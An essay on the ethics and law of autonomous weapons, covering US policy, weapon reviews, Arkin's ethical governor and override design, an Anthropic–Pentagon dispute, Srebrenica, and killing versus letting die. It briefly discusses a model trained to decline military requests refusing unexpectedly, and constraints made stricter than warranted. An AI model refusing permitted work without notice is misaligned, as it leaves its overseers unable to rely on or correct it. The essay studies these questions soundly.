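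The department can also change or waive parts of its policy. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the department on 5 June 2026 to update the whole directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

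Congress could make the human-judgement standard harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put the standard into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. If the bill passed with that language, a defence secretary could still interpret "appropriate" broadly but could not remove the standard.

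An April 2026 revision of the department's targeting doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that US forces may need completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine concerns the future and the official was describing current practice.

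A policy also has little effect if the people building weapons don't follow it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's 2021 principles on responsible AI, and that three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. The principles are also only a memo, not a formal directive like 3000.09.

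### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state does this itself and does not have to publish the result, and no international body checks it. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

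Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon have to examine its constraints as well as its warhead. They might approve a drone for a long patrol over a battlefield only if it aborts attacks when people surrender. A software update can therefore change the result of the review, even if the hardware stays the same. If approval depends on this rule, the state also needs some way to ensure that units do not remove it.

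These reviews can delay weapons that soldiers need. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Removing an armed drone's rule on surrender should count as such a change.

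The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable, since an enemy drone could kill soldiers at a base while the weapon that would have stopped it awaits approval. But counter-drone weapons mostly shoot at machines, and ten days looks much less adequate for a weapon that must distinguish a family from four fighters.

### Mission rules and factory settings

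A weapon that passes its review still needs rules of engagement for each mission. One person writes them, and another translates them into code. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, holds both responsible. The translator's part is easy to overlook. For example, the drone let a single truck pass because its only obligation concerned convoys, but an engineer had defined "convoy", and the commander might never have seen the definition.

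The manufacturer decides which of these rules the weapon can enforce. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still has to approve each attack. The Just Security article attributes this requirement partly to the drone's design and partly to standard operating procedure. An army can change a procedure with an order, but adding a missing capability takes engineering work.

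A manufacturer may also have little control over how its weapons are used after the sale. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, says an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. A 2021 UN report on Libya described Kargu-2 attacks on convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts took this to mean that the drone was fully autonomous, which STM disputes. If the analysts are right, the user did not follow the company's instructions.

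American law limits a manufacturer's liability to the victims of a bad design. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from certain design claims if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers it knew about. A company that built a weapon with a weak rule for recognising surrender could therefore have a good defence if it followed exactly the rule the government had approved.

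### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin and his students wanted the people who use a weapon to know what they are accepting responsibility for. Their prototype "responsibility advisor" is software that leads the operator through five steps before a mission:

1. It checks the operator's identity, authority and date of training.
2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved.
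3. The operator reads each obligation to fire in plain language and accepts it separately.
4. The operator reviews and accepts any prohibitions that have changed since training.
5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor then passes the rules to the ethical governor. The design lets people change the permanent rules between missions, including those from the law of war, but the operator must learn of any change and accept its consequences in writing. A developer who adds a rule must take responsibility for its wording.

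During the mission, the governor sets a value called permission to fire, and the operator can reverse it:

| Governor's answer | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The weapon cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | No | The weapon can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The weapon cannot fire |

Overriding the system to fire requires more safeguards than overriding it to stop an attack. One person can stop an attack immediately from the console, without first reading an explanation. Firing when the governor is withholding fire requires coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The advisor shows the operator every prohibition the attack might violate, with the reasons, and the operator must acknowledge each one. The advisor can also indicate when no prohibition applies and the governor is holding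 fire only because it has no obligation to attack. The system reports the override and, under the proposal, would also notify lawyers in the US military and international authorities.

The table is an "exclusive or", a logical operation that gives permission when exactly one of the two inputs is true. If the software applies it literally and stores a single override value, an override meant to stop an attack can later permit one. Suppose the governor approves the attack on the truck, and the operator overrides it because she thinks the passengers are a family. Then the passengers raise their hands, and the governor withdraws its approval. If her override is still in force, the formula now gives permission to fire. The two-key requirement should prevent this, but only if the software applies it again whenever the governor's decision changes. A separate stop command that always takes priority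 would be safer.

The published test of the advisor was very limited. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user, and the system displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two missions. Arkin and colleagues did not yet know whether such advice makes people obey the law more often. An operator who has clicked through the same warnings 50 times may well stop reading them.

### The dilemma of the override

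One of the test missions was based on video of an American Apache helicopter firing on three insurgents who were planting a bomb. Two died and one was wounded, and the pilot was then told to kill the wounded man. A drone with Arkin's rules would refuse to fire on him. But if the instruction came from the operator's immediate superior, the two people who hold the keys to override it would be the one who ordered the killing and the one who had agreed to carry it out.

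Requiring two keys offers real protection against a lone operator acting in anger, but much less against a crime ordered from above. The report to outside authorities might deter such a crime, but the man would be dead by the time anyone read the report.

A designer could leave out the override that permits firing. Arkin and colleagues think this may be wise, since the system could then "only err on the side of not firing". They consider keeping the override because Walzer thought leaders might have to break the law of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe", and would still bear the guilt. Walzer had in mind dangers on the scale of a Nazi victory, so the deaths of 20 villagers would probably not qualify.

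A better reason to keep the override is that the machine may be wrong. Suppose the four fighters have painted a red cross on their truck, and the operator knows from a reliable source that it is fake. Overriding the constraint would then be lawful and would save the village. Without an override, engineers who wrote a rule months earlier have in effect made the final decision, and the commander accountable for the mission cannot correct it.

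This loss matters less when the operator can send another weapon or warn the village. In the truck example she can do neither, but she also can't override the drone, because jamming has cut the link. The dilemma is therefore sharpest when she can reach the drone but has no other way to stop the fighters.

The choice can differ from rule to rule. An engineer could allow an override where the governor lacks an obligation to fire or may have misread an emblem, but not where it detects surrender, since there is hardly ever a lawful reason to shoot people who have surrendered. Some villagers might still die because the software mistook a driver's wave for surrender and held fire. Whoever chose the rule would have accepted that risk in advance to prevent deliberate killings.

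Even when no operator can override a rule, the army's technicians may be able to remove it by replacing the weapon's software. A government that intends to attack civilians can also order weapons without the rule. Constraints are therefore most useful to armies that want to obey the law and worry about their own members' mistakes and crimes.

### When the supplier refuses

A company that supplies the software may also set limits on its use. In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, clashed openly with the Defense Department over such limits. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

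Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule out such weapons permanently. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and its officials objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

Despite the limits, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Glavcom reports, again citing the *Washington Post*. Claude was recommending targets, whereas Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons.

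A developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the customer does, and it has good reason not to sell the model for tasks it cannot do safely. However, the public can hold a government to account for how it fights but cannot vote out a company's executives. A supplier's refusal also prevents a use only while no competitor is willing to provide something similar.

The timing of a company's refusal makes a large moral difference. If the company declines before signing a contract, the army can look for another supplier or change its plans. If it disables the drone's software while the truck is on the road, it may cause a missed engagement without knowing anything about the truck.

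The June memorandum targets this second kind of refusal. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify one without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated aim is "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

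The effect on a constraint inside the weapon is less clear. If the government approves a rule against firing on people who surrender, and the company cannot change it after delivery, the company seems to have kept no power to prevent use. A general-purpose model trained by its developer to decline certain military requests is a harder case, because the military might not discover the refusal until it needed the system. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Officials could read this as a reason to demand an override for every constraint, including the one on surrender.

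## Whether holding fire can be a moral wrong

A commander who lets the four fighters drive past the drone breaks no rule in the law of war. He may still act wrongly, because people can have moral duties that the law does not impose. Suppose the radio link works and an operator watching the truck on her screen decides whether the drone fires. If she can do wrong by holding fire, then a constraint that makes the drone hold fire in the same situation also needs a justification.

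### The argument for a duty to fire

1. Anyone who can prevent a grave wrong at an acceptable moral cost ought to prevent it.
2. Firing would prevent a grave wrong.
3. The people in the truck are liable to attack, and the expected harm to anyone else is proportionate.
4. Therefore, it is wrong to hold fire.

Philosophers call people liable to attack if, because of their own conduct, attacking them does not wrong them. The four fighters are a clear case, because they are on their way to murder 20 people. Nobody else is on the road and the operator is in no danger, so the harm done by firing seems morally acceptable. If she lets the truck pass because she doesn't want four deaths on her conscience, the villagers' families could reasonably complain that she valued her peace of mind above 20 lives.

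The argument can succeed even if letting people die is less bad than killing them, since a lesser wrong is still a wrong. But the first premise requires only that the operator prevent the massacre, and firing at the truck is just one way to do that. If she could telephone the village in time for everyone to leave, she could hold fire and still do her duty. The conclusion therefore needs the further premise that she has no less harmful way to prevent the killing. The truck example partly supplies this, since only the drone can stop the truck in time, but the drone might be able to do so without killing anyone.

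### Stopping the truck without killing

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood thinks less lethal options undermine the whole case for lethal autonomous weapons. He grants their supporters' most optimistic claims, such as that the weapons will aim better than people and can take risks no soldier should have to take. But an army wins by putting enemy fighters out of action, which does not require killing them. A machine this capable could aim for the legs or lower torso. Killing would then be unnecessary, and Article 35 of Additional Protocol I bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

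Lawyers dispute whether soldiers must ever wound or capture a lawful target rather than kill them. The ICRC's guidance on direct participation tells attackers to use the least harmful means, but Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected it. Wood tries to avoid this dispute by relying on rules about weapons instead of rules about soldiers' choices. He considers an autonomous weapon's aiming policy part of its design.

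The moral point is easier to accept than the legal one. The operator would fire to stop a massacre, so if she could strand the fighters far from the village by wrecking their engine, she would have no reason to kill them. But a missile that wrecks the engine of a moving truck will probably kill people in the cab. Wood accepts that shots at the legs can also be fatal, and that necessity does not rule out a lethal weapon if it is more effective. The operator therefore still has a duty to fire when no less harmful option would work. Whoever sent the drone out with only a missile may then share the blame for the deaths.

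When killing is necessary, Wood wants the weapon to refer the decision to a person first, but it cannot do so with the link jammed. The truck case therefore seems to meet both of his conditions for letting a machine make a lethal decision alone: killing is necessary, and no human controller can decide. It is less clear that one unusual case justifies building such weapons.

### What the operator can know

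Uncertainty about the passengers affects both the second and third premises. If the four are a family, they are not liable to attack, and killing them prevents nothing. The operator can act only on the evidence she has or could reasonably get. If she sees four figures and a tarpaulin, looks as closely as she can, and holds fire because she still can't tell who they are, the villagers may die without her having done anything wrong. If she could have identified the fighters by flying lower but didn't bother, she is at fault.

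She may also be sure about the passengers but doubt that firing would help. A second truck may be approaching by another road, or the fighters' comrades may take revenge on the village. Her reason to fire weakens as the chance of saving anyone falls, but it does not disappear at any obvious point.

### Who has the duty

The first premise is meant to apply to anyone, but it is doubtful that it does when prevention means killing. Suppose a farmer on a hillside sees the truck and happens to have a rifle. He ought to do something, but the fighters would shoot back, and few people would blame him for phoning the village instead of shooting.

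The danger to the farmer is only part of the explanation. Even if he could safely fly an armed drone from his kitchen, it would still be far from clear that he should use it. He has no training, no access to intelligence reports and no one to answer to. If everyone in his position acted on their own judgement, many would kill the wrong people. Societies therefore have good reason to leave such decisions to people with a protective role, who then owe the villagers more than a bystander does.

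A soldier ordered to stop the truck has a duty to fire, but she owes that duty to her superiors, who can release her from it. They cannot cancel the villagers' claim on her just by changing their minds.

Soldiers also owe one another protection. If the four fighters were driving to attack a camp of sleeping soldiers, the operator's comrades would expect her to fire. The argument above does not explain this duty very well, because soldiers are lawful targets and killing them in their sleep may not be a wrong, at least in law. A better explanation is that comrades rely on one another for their lives.

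A mandate from the UN Security Council can give peacekeepers a duty to protect civilians. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (2014), in *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates*, reasons that when the Council authorises a mission to use force to protect civilians, the mission is legally required to do so, within its capabilities, if civilians in its area are under attack or in imminent danger. This is close to a legal duty to fire, though it comes from the mandate rather than the law of war. Some countries that supply troops disagreed and told the reviewers that force was justified only when peacekeepers were defending themselves.

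The 1948 Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide, defined as certain acts, such as killing, committed to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) described this as an obligation of effort. The convention does not specify how states must fulfil the obligation, and the court held that the obligation was too general for individuals to rely on directly in a Dutch court. A government that knows of a planned genocide may have to act, but the convention does not require a particular soldier to fire at a particular truck.

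### Srebrenica

The court was ruling on a claim by relatives of men killed after the fall of Srebrenica, a town in Bosnia that the UN had declared a "safe area" in 1993. Bosnian Serb forces captured it on 11 July 1995 and killed about 7,000 Muslim men. Dutchbat, a Dutch battalion under UN command, was there to protect the area.

The UN's duty to these people was much stronger than a bystander's, because a force that disarms people and promises to protect them takes on a duty to do so. In March 1993, its commander in the region had told a crowd in the town that they were under UN protection and that he would not abandon them. Under an agreement the next month, the town's defenders were to hand their weapons to the UN force. When the Bosnian Serbs attacked in July 1995, the defenders repeatedly asked for the weapons back, and Dutchbat refused.

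The force was also weak. A UN commander had estimated that deterring attacks on Bosnia's safe areas would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Security Council chose a "light option" of around 7,600, backed by the threat of air power. From May 1995, the mission's instructions put the security of UN personnel above its mandate. On 9 July, Dutchbat received an order to block the advance on the town with the means available. The next day, the Dutch defence minister said on television that the safety of Dutch soldiers was the top priority.

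Dutchbat soldiers who withdrew from observation posts on 8 and 9 July did not fire on the Bosnian Serbs. They let the attackers disarm them, handed over armoured vehicles and taught the attackers to drive them. Dutchbat requested air support several times, but aircraft did not drop bombs until the afternoon of 11 July, less than two hours before the town fell.

About 25,000 refugees gathered in and around Dutchbat's compound, according to the court's summary, *Dutch State bears very limited liability in 'Mothers of Srebrenica' case* (2019). The judges reached different conclusions about the battalion's conduct before and during the evacuation:

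| What Dutchbat did or failed to do | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fire on the advancing Bosnian Serbs | Dutch state not liable | Dutchbat was acting for the UN |
| Kept helping to evacuate refugees outside the compound on 13 July | Not wrongful | Stopping would not have reduced the danger to the men |
| Did not offer about 350 men inside the compound the choice to stay | Wrongful | Staying would have given them a small chance of escape |

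The first ruling establishes only that the Dutch state did not control the decisions to hold fire. It does not settle whether those decisions were wrong. The same court had held in 2012 that the UN was immune from suit, so the relatives could not get an answer by suing the UN in the Netherlands instead.

In judging the evacuation, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands asked whether Dutchbat's command knew, or ought to have known, that the men were at real risk, and whether it had failed to take measures that one could reasonably expect in a war. By the evening of 12 July, the command had enough evidence of the danger. A lieutenant who inspected a house where the attackers were holding men reported that he "could smell death", and soldiers had heard shots at intervals in the night.

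This test resembles the argument for a duty to fire, including its second premise. The Bosnian Serbs would have taken the men outside the compound whether or not Dutchbat helped with the evacuation, and its help kept women and children from being trampled. But the attackers did not know about the 350 men inside. The court estimated that these men would have had a 10% chance of escaping if Dutchbat had let them stay, down from the court of appeal's estimate of 30%. It therefore ordered the state to pay 10% of the relatives' damages.

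A 10% chance of survival for each of 350 men amounts to 35 expected survivors. An omission can evidently be wrongful even if acting would probably have failed. But Dutchbat could have offered these men a choice without killing anyone, whereas firing on the attackers would have killed people, perhaps including refugees. The ruling supports the view that soldiers with a protective role can wrong people by doing nothing, but it supports a duty to fire only indirectly.

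### How often peacekeepers respond

In 2014, the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services examined how eight peacekeeping missions carried out their mandates to protect civilians, and interviewed 170 people. It identified 507 incidents involving civilians in the Secretary-General's reports for 2010 to 2013. Missions reported an immediate response, whether political or military, to 101 of them (20%). The rate ranged from 68% in Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, to less than 10% in Haiti and in South Sudan.

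In most of the other 80% of cases, no peacekeepers were on the scene and none arrived during the attack, so not all of these cases were decisions to hold fire. But peacekeepers who were there almost never used force. Only three missions said they had ever fired a shot with lethal intent, and only four had ever fired a warning shot. No mission reported any response during the ten deadliest attacks, which killed at least 2,200 civilians in total.

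Troops were most likely to use force to protect civilians when they were also defending themselves or UN staff and property. Sometimes a show of force was enough. In December 2011, about 8,000 armed youths approached the town of Pibor in South Sudan after destroying a neighbouring town, and the UN mission moved armoured vehicles into position to help the national army turn the youths back. Such cases are another reason why the argument for a duty to fire should include the missing premise about less harmful alternatives.

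The reviewers found several reasons for the inaction. Some governments told their contingents not to use force, and commanders in the field often consulted their own capitals before obeying an order. Missions also thought they were too weak to use force. When rebels took the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012, UN leaders argued that the mission could only support the national army, which had fled. But the mission's mandate to protect civilians also allowed it to act alone. Soldiers feared courts martial or prosecution if they used too much force, and one person told the reviewers that there were no penalties for inaction.

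The news site Rappler reported that Hervé Ladsous, then the UN's peacekeeping chief, regretted that the study had not highlighted the central role of host nations in protecting civilians. Host nations do bear the first responsibility, but that does not excuse a mission when the host government cannot or will not act. A lack of resources may also explain less than the missions claimed. The International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020) reports that a later finding by the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) challenged the common view that a lack of resources caused the poor responses. *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (OIOS, 2018) notes that a 2017 review still found non-response to be a central issue.

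The remark about penalties probably applies to weapon designers too. An engineer who expects an inquiry if the drone kills a family, but not if it lets four killers pass, has a strong incentive to make the constraint stricter than it should be. Recording and reviewing missed engagements would reduce that bias, although they are much harder to investigate than shots that were fired.

### Sparing soldiers unnecessary risk

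Soldiers who hold fire often do so because acting would put them in danger. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. He concluded that a military fighting for a just cause has a duty to use a remotely piloted drone in place of a crewed aircraft if it can do so without losing much capability. He did not extend this conclusion to autonomous weapons, because he thought the objections to them were strong enough to override the principle.

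In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Erich Riesen argues that Strawser considered too few risks. Soldiers also suffer depression, trauma and guilt, so Riesen says a state should spare them unnecessary moral and psychological risk as well as lethal risk. If autonomous weapons obeyed the law of war as reliably as piloted drones do on average, he argues, fewer young people would have to decide whether to kill, and there would be strong moral reasons to use the weapons. He presents this as a case against banning their development and leaves open whether the reasons against using them are stronger.

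Riesen uses "moral risk" to mean the risk of becoming blameworthy. He compares a lone commander who approves a strike that kills three civilians with a panel of 11 people who approve the same strike. He thinks the panel is better, even if it is no more likely to be right, because it spreads the blame. In his view, blame becomes disproportionately worse as more of it falls on one person. For example, if the badness of blame grew with the square of each person's share, 11 units on the commander would count as 121, while one unit on each panel member would add up to 11. He expects autonomous weapons to spread blame similarly among designers, testers, commanders and regulators.

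This assumes that people divide a fixed amount of blame among themselves. But if 11 people knowingly approve a wrongful killing, each may be fully to blame, in which case the panel multiplies the blame instead of reducing it. In response to a related worry, Riesen argues that spreading responsibility cannot make a machine careless. It could still make the people who design and launch it careless.

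Neither Strawser's principle nor Riesen's extension creates a duty to fire, since both concern how a state equips its forces. But they do affect the argument's first premise, because a state that can protect a village with machines can no longer cite danger to its soldiers as a reason to leave the village undefended. Strawser's principle gives little support to a general policy of putting soldiers' safety first, as the instructions at Srebrenica did, because it opposes unnecessary risk, and some risk may be necessary to protect civilians.

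### The freedom to spare an enemy

Shany and Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons could obey the law as well as people do, or better. They object that such weapons would kill everyone the law allows them to kill.

The law of war permits some harm but never requires it. Shany and Shereshevsky describe this permitted harm as a ceiling, and the harm that armies actually do within the law as a floor. The gap between the two includes every enemy whom a soldier could lawfully have killed but spared, for whatever reason. Shany and Shereshevsky consider this gap essential to making war more humane. A weapon programmed to attack every lawful target it finds would close the gap, because its programming would require attacks that the law only permits.

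Walzer's "naked soldier" examples in *Just and Unjust Wars* include several soldiers who spared an enemy in this way. One is the writer George Orwell, who was fighting in the Spanish Civil War when he saw an enemy soldier, probably carrying a message, run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself". He also admitted that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at 100 yards.

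Other writers use such cases to argue that war needs compassion. The usual reply is that soldiers also feel anger and fear, which lead them to kill people they should spare. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this reply by defending choice itself, even when a soldier spares someone on a whim. They connect choice with human dignity, which they think includes the belief that people partly shape their own lives and that their fate is not entirely fixed in advance. A soldier keeps some of his humanity because he can refuse to pull the trigger, and his target can hope that he will refuse. If a machine replaces the soldier, neither the person who launched it nor its target can reasonably believe the outcome might change.

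They do not claim this settles the matter. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering in war, that benefit might outweigh the loss of choice. But they think the loss means that anyone who wants to justify the weapons by their results needs a stronger case.

The argument is strongest for enemies who pose no immediate threat. Orwell had no particular reason to think that sparing the man would kill anyone, though a message he carried might have led to deaths later. The operator who spares the four fighters knows that 20 villagers will die as a result. The law allows that choice, but it does not follow that morality does. Her freedom to spare a lawful target conflicts with her duty to protect the villagers only if sparing the target would let a serious wrong happen, and then the villagers' lives seem to matter more than her freedom. They also have dignity, and no more chance to shape their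 own fate than the fighters do.

The claim about hope also seems to apply to older weapons. An artillery crew firing at coordinates 20 km away will never see the people under the shell, who cannot appeal to anyone. Shany and Shereshevsky could answer that the crew can still refuse to fire, but a commander can also refuse to launch an autonomous drone. The two cases differ most when the drone circles for hours after launch, because the commander then decides long before anyone knows whom it will kill.

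### Programming restraint

An autonomous weapon need not attack every target the law permits. Engineers could program it to spare some lawful targets, such as soldiers who are bathing or asleep and pose no immediate danger. The ethical governor already holds fire unless it has an obligation to attack, so whoever writes the obligations can keep the number of deaths well below what the law allows.

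Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a weapon designed to show mercy would weaken their argument about the structure of the law. They are less sure that it would answer their argument about choice, because the weapon's mercy would follow from its design. They also see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and worry that a machine that imitates human restraint might also imitate human fear and revenge. This last worry applies to a system that learns from soldiers' behaviour, but much less to a written rule against attacking people who are asleep.

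Unpredictability does not seem to matter in itself. A drone that spared one lawful target in ten at random would give its targets some hope, but it would hardly seem to respect anyone's dignity. On the road to the village, it would sometimes let the massacre happen for no reason. Orwell's mercy is appealing because he saw something in the man and responded to it, which a random choice does not do.

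A written rule can achieve part of what Orwell did. It might spare more people than soldiers do, since most soldiers may not be as merciful as the ones in Walzer's examples. But it cannot easily respond to a detail that nobody foresaw, and no engineer would have listed a man holding up his trousers among the reasons to hold fire. The best form of Shany and Shereshevsky's argument may therefore be that people can recognise new reasons for mercy during an attack, and that rules written in advance will miss some of them. How much this matters depends on how often soldiers spare people for such reasons, which Walzer's examples cannot show.

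### A weapon with no life to defend

A soldier who thinks someone is about to shoot him may have to fire before he can be certain. A drone has no life to lose, so it has no claim to self-defence. Wood argues that a robot can wait, or move closer to see and hear more, because saving it is not worth an innocent person's life. The Blog of the APA article similarly concludes that people may reasonably demand more certainty about targets, and less harm to civilians, from autonomous weapons than from soldiers.

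Whether it is wrong for a drone to hold fire depends on who would suffer if it waited. Suppose a man in a truck points a rifle at the drone, and nobody else is in danger. A pilot in a low-flying helicopter might be justified in shooting him in self-defense, but the drone should fly away or accept the damage, since he may be a frightened father who thinks it is about to attack his family. Wood acknowledges that the money spent on replacing the drone could have helped people elsewhere, but this is rarely a good enough reason to kill someone.

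If the four are fighters on their way to the village, the villagers still bear the risk of waiting, and if the drone is guarding a patrol that is about to come under fire, the soldiers do. The drone may also have to preserve itself for other people's sake. If the man with the rifle is a fighter and the drone is the village's only protection, letting him shoot it down would leave 20 people defenceless.

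A machine can therefore hold fire more readily than a soldier when only the machine is at risk, but its inaction is harder to excuse than a soldier's when other people are in danger. A commander can send it into places where he would hesitate to send peacekeepers and use it in ways that would be reckless with a crew on board. UN guidance lists placing troops between attackers and civilians as one way to protect people. A drone could do something similar by landing on the road in front of the truck. Fighters might drive over it, but a father with his family would probably stop, so the truck's response would give some evidence of who was inside before anyone was killed.

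## The moral difference between killing and letting die

The operator can fire and kill the people in the truck, or hold fire and let the villagers die. When the four passengers are fighters on their way to a massacre, the difference between killing and letting die hardly matters, because the fighters are liable to be attacked and killing them wrongs nobody. It matters much more when firing would also kill someone innocent. Suppose a farmer and his three children are walking so close to the truck that the missile would kill them too. The operator must then either kill all four of them or let 20 villagers die.

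If killing is no worse than letting die, she has more reason to fire than to hold fire, because fewer innocent people would die. But many philosophers accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal. On that view, she may have to hold fire even though five times as many innocent people will die.

### Acts, omissions and intentions

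An act is something an agent does, and an omission is something the agent leaves undone. People easily confuse this distinction with the one between doing and allowing harm, because most killings are acts and most cases of letting die are omissions. But switching off a life-support machine is an act that can count as letting die.

Suppose a dying patient asks his doctor to turn off his ventilator, the doctor does so, and the patient dies within minutes. Although flipping the switch is an act, the standard view in medical ethics is that the doctor only lets the patient die of a disease that the ventilator had kept from killing him. But if the patient's nephew sneaks in and flips the same switch to get his inheritance, the nephew seems to have killed him.

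Persson and Savulescu (2005) criticise the standard view in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. They argue that a doctor who withdraws treatment in this way causes the patient's death, though she may be right to do so. They discuss Tony Bland, a British patient in a persistent vegetative state. The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorised the removal of his feeding tube and regarded this as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu agree that not replacing a bag of nutrition when it runs out lets the patient die, but they do not accept that removing the tube does.

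Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, defends the standard view by separating two meanings of killing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, a person causes a death in a wide sense if her conduct is causally relevant to it, but in a narrow sense only if she does the harm rather than allows it. This still leaves the hard question of what counts as doing harm.

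Omissions can also do harm. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, points out that an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled. Jonathan Bennett gave the example of a man who finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. If he moves at all, she will be able to breathe, but he stays perfectly still and she suffocates. He seems to have killed her by keeping still.

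Whether someone intends a death is a separate question from whether she does or allows it. McMahan (1994) notes that common-sense morality classes the killing of civilians in war as terrorism only if the killer intends their deaths, and may permit it as a foreseen side effect if the harm is minimal and proportionate. But people can also intend the deaths they allow, as the operator's options show:

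| | She intends the deaths | She only foresees the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| She kills | She fires at the farmer's family to terrorise the village | She fires at the fighters, knowing that the blast will also kill the family |
| She lets people die | She holds fire because she wants the villagers dead | She holds fire to spare the family, knowing that the fighters will reach the village |

### Foot's rescue cases

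Philippa Foot once thought that the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms that an agent foresees but does not intend, explained people's judgements about killing. She changed her mind after comparing several pairs of cases.

The driver of a runaway tram can only steer between two tracks, one with five men working on it and the other with one. In a second case, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge finds the culprit for a crime, and he can satisfy them only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man but are appalled at the idea of framing someone. The doctrine of double effect gives a neat explanation, because the judge needs the innocent man to die, while the driver would be glad if the man on the track jumped clear.

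Foot prefers an explanation based on the distinction between negative duties, to refrain from injuring people, and positive duties, to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to breach a negative duty in order to fulfil a positive one, and the duty to avoid injuring people is generally stricter than the duty to help them.

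To decide between the explanations, Foot imagines a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be an unintended side effect, so the doctrine of double effect seems to treat this case like giving a scarce drug to five patients who each need a fifth of it instead of to one who needs it all. Foot thinks the cases are plainly different, because doctors who share out the drug choose whom to help, whereas the hospital would injure one patient to help the others.

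The operator who fires beside the farmer's family is in much the same position as the hospital. She does not want the family to die, but she would kill them as a side effect of rescuing the village. Foot's distinction therefore counts against firing, while double effect permits it if the harm is proportionate. The law of war is closer to double effect on this point, because its proportionality rule allows some foreseen civilian deaths.

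A stricter duty to help does not seem to remove the difficulty. Foot observes that parents have a very strict duty to feed their children but may not commit murder to do it. Likewise, a soldier assigned to protect the village has a strong duty to save it, but that does not automatically entitle her to kill the farmer. Foot claims that the numbers do not always settle the matter. She does not say that nobody may ever injure one person to help others, however much is at stake.

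Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation by replacing the driver with a bystander at a switch. The bystander would kill one person by turning the tram and would merely let five die by leaving it alone. Many people still think he may turn it. Thomson later decided that he may not, partly because most bystanders would not turn the tram onto themselves if they could, and so are not entitled to turn it onto a stranger. Frances Kamm offered a different reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the tram alone, which would be hard to explain if killing five were no worse than letting five die.

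### Whose body it is

Foot's cases suggest that negative duties are stricter than positive ones, but they don't show why. Warren Quinn tried to explain this. He called an agent's part in a harm positive if her most direct contribution is an action, and negative if it is a failure to prevent the harm. Positive agency violates a right not to be harmed, which he thought is much harder to override than a right to help.

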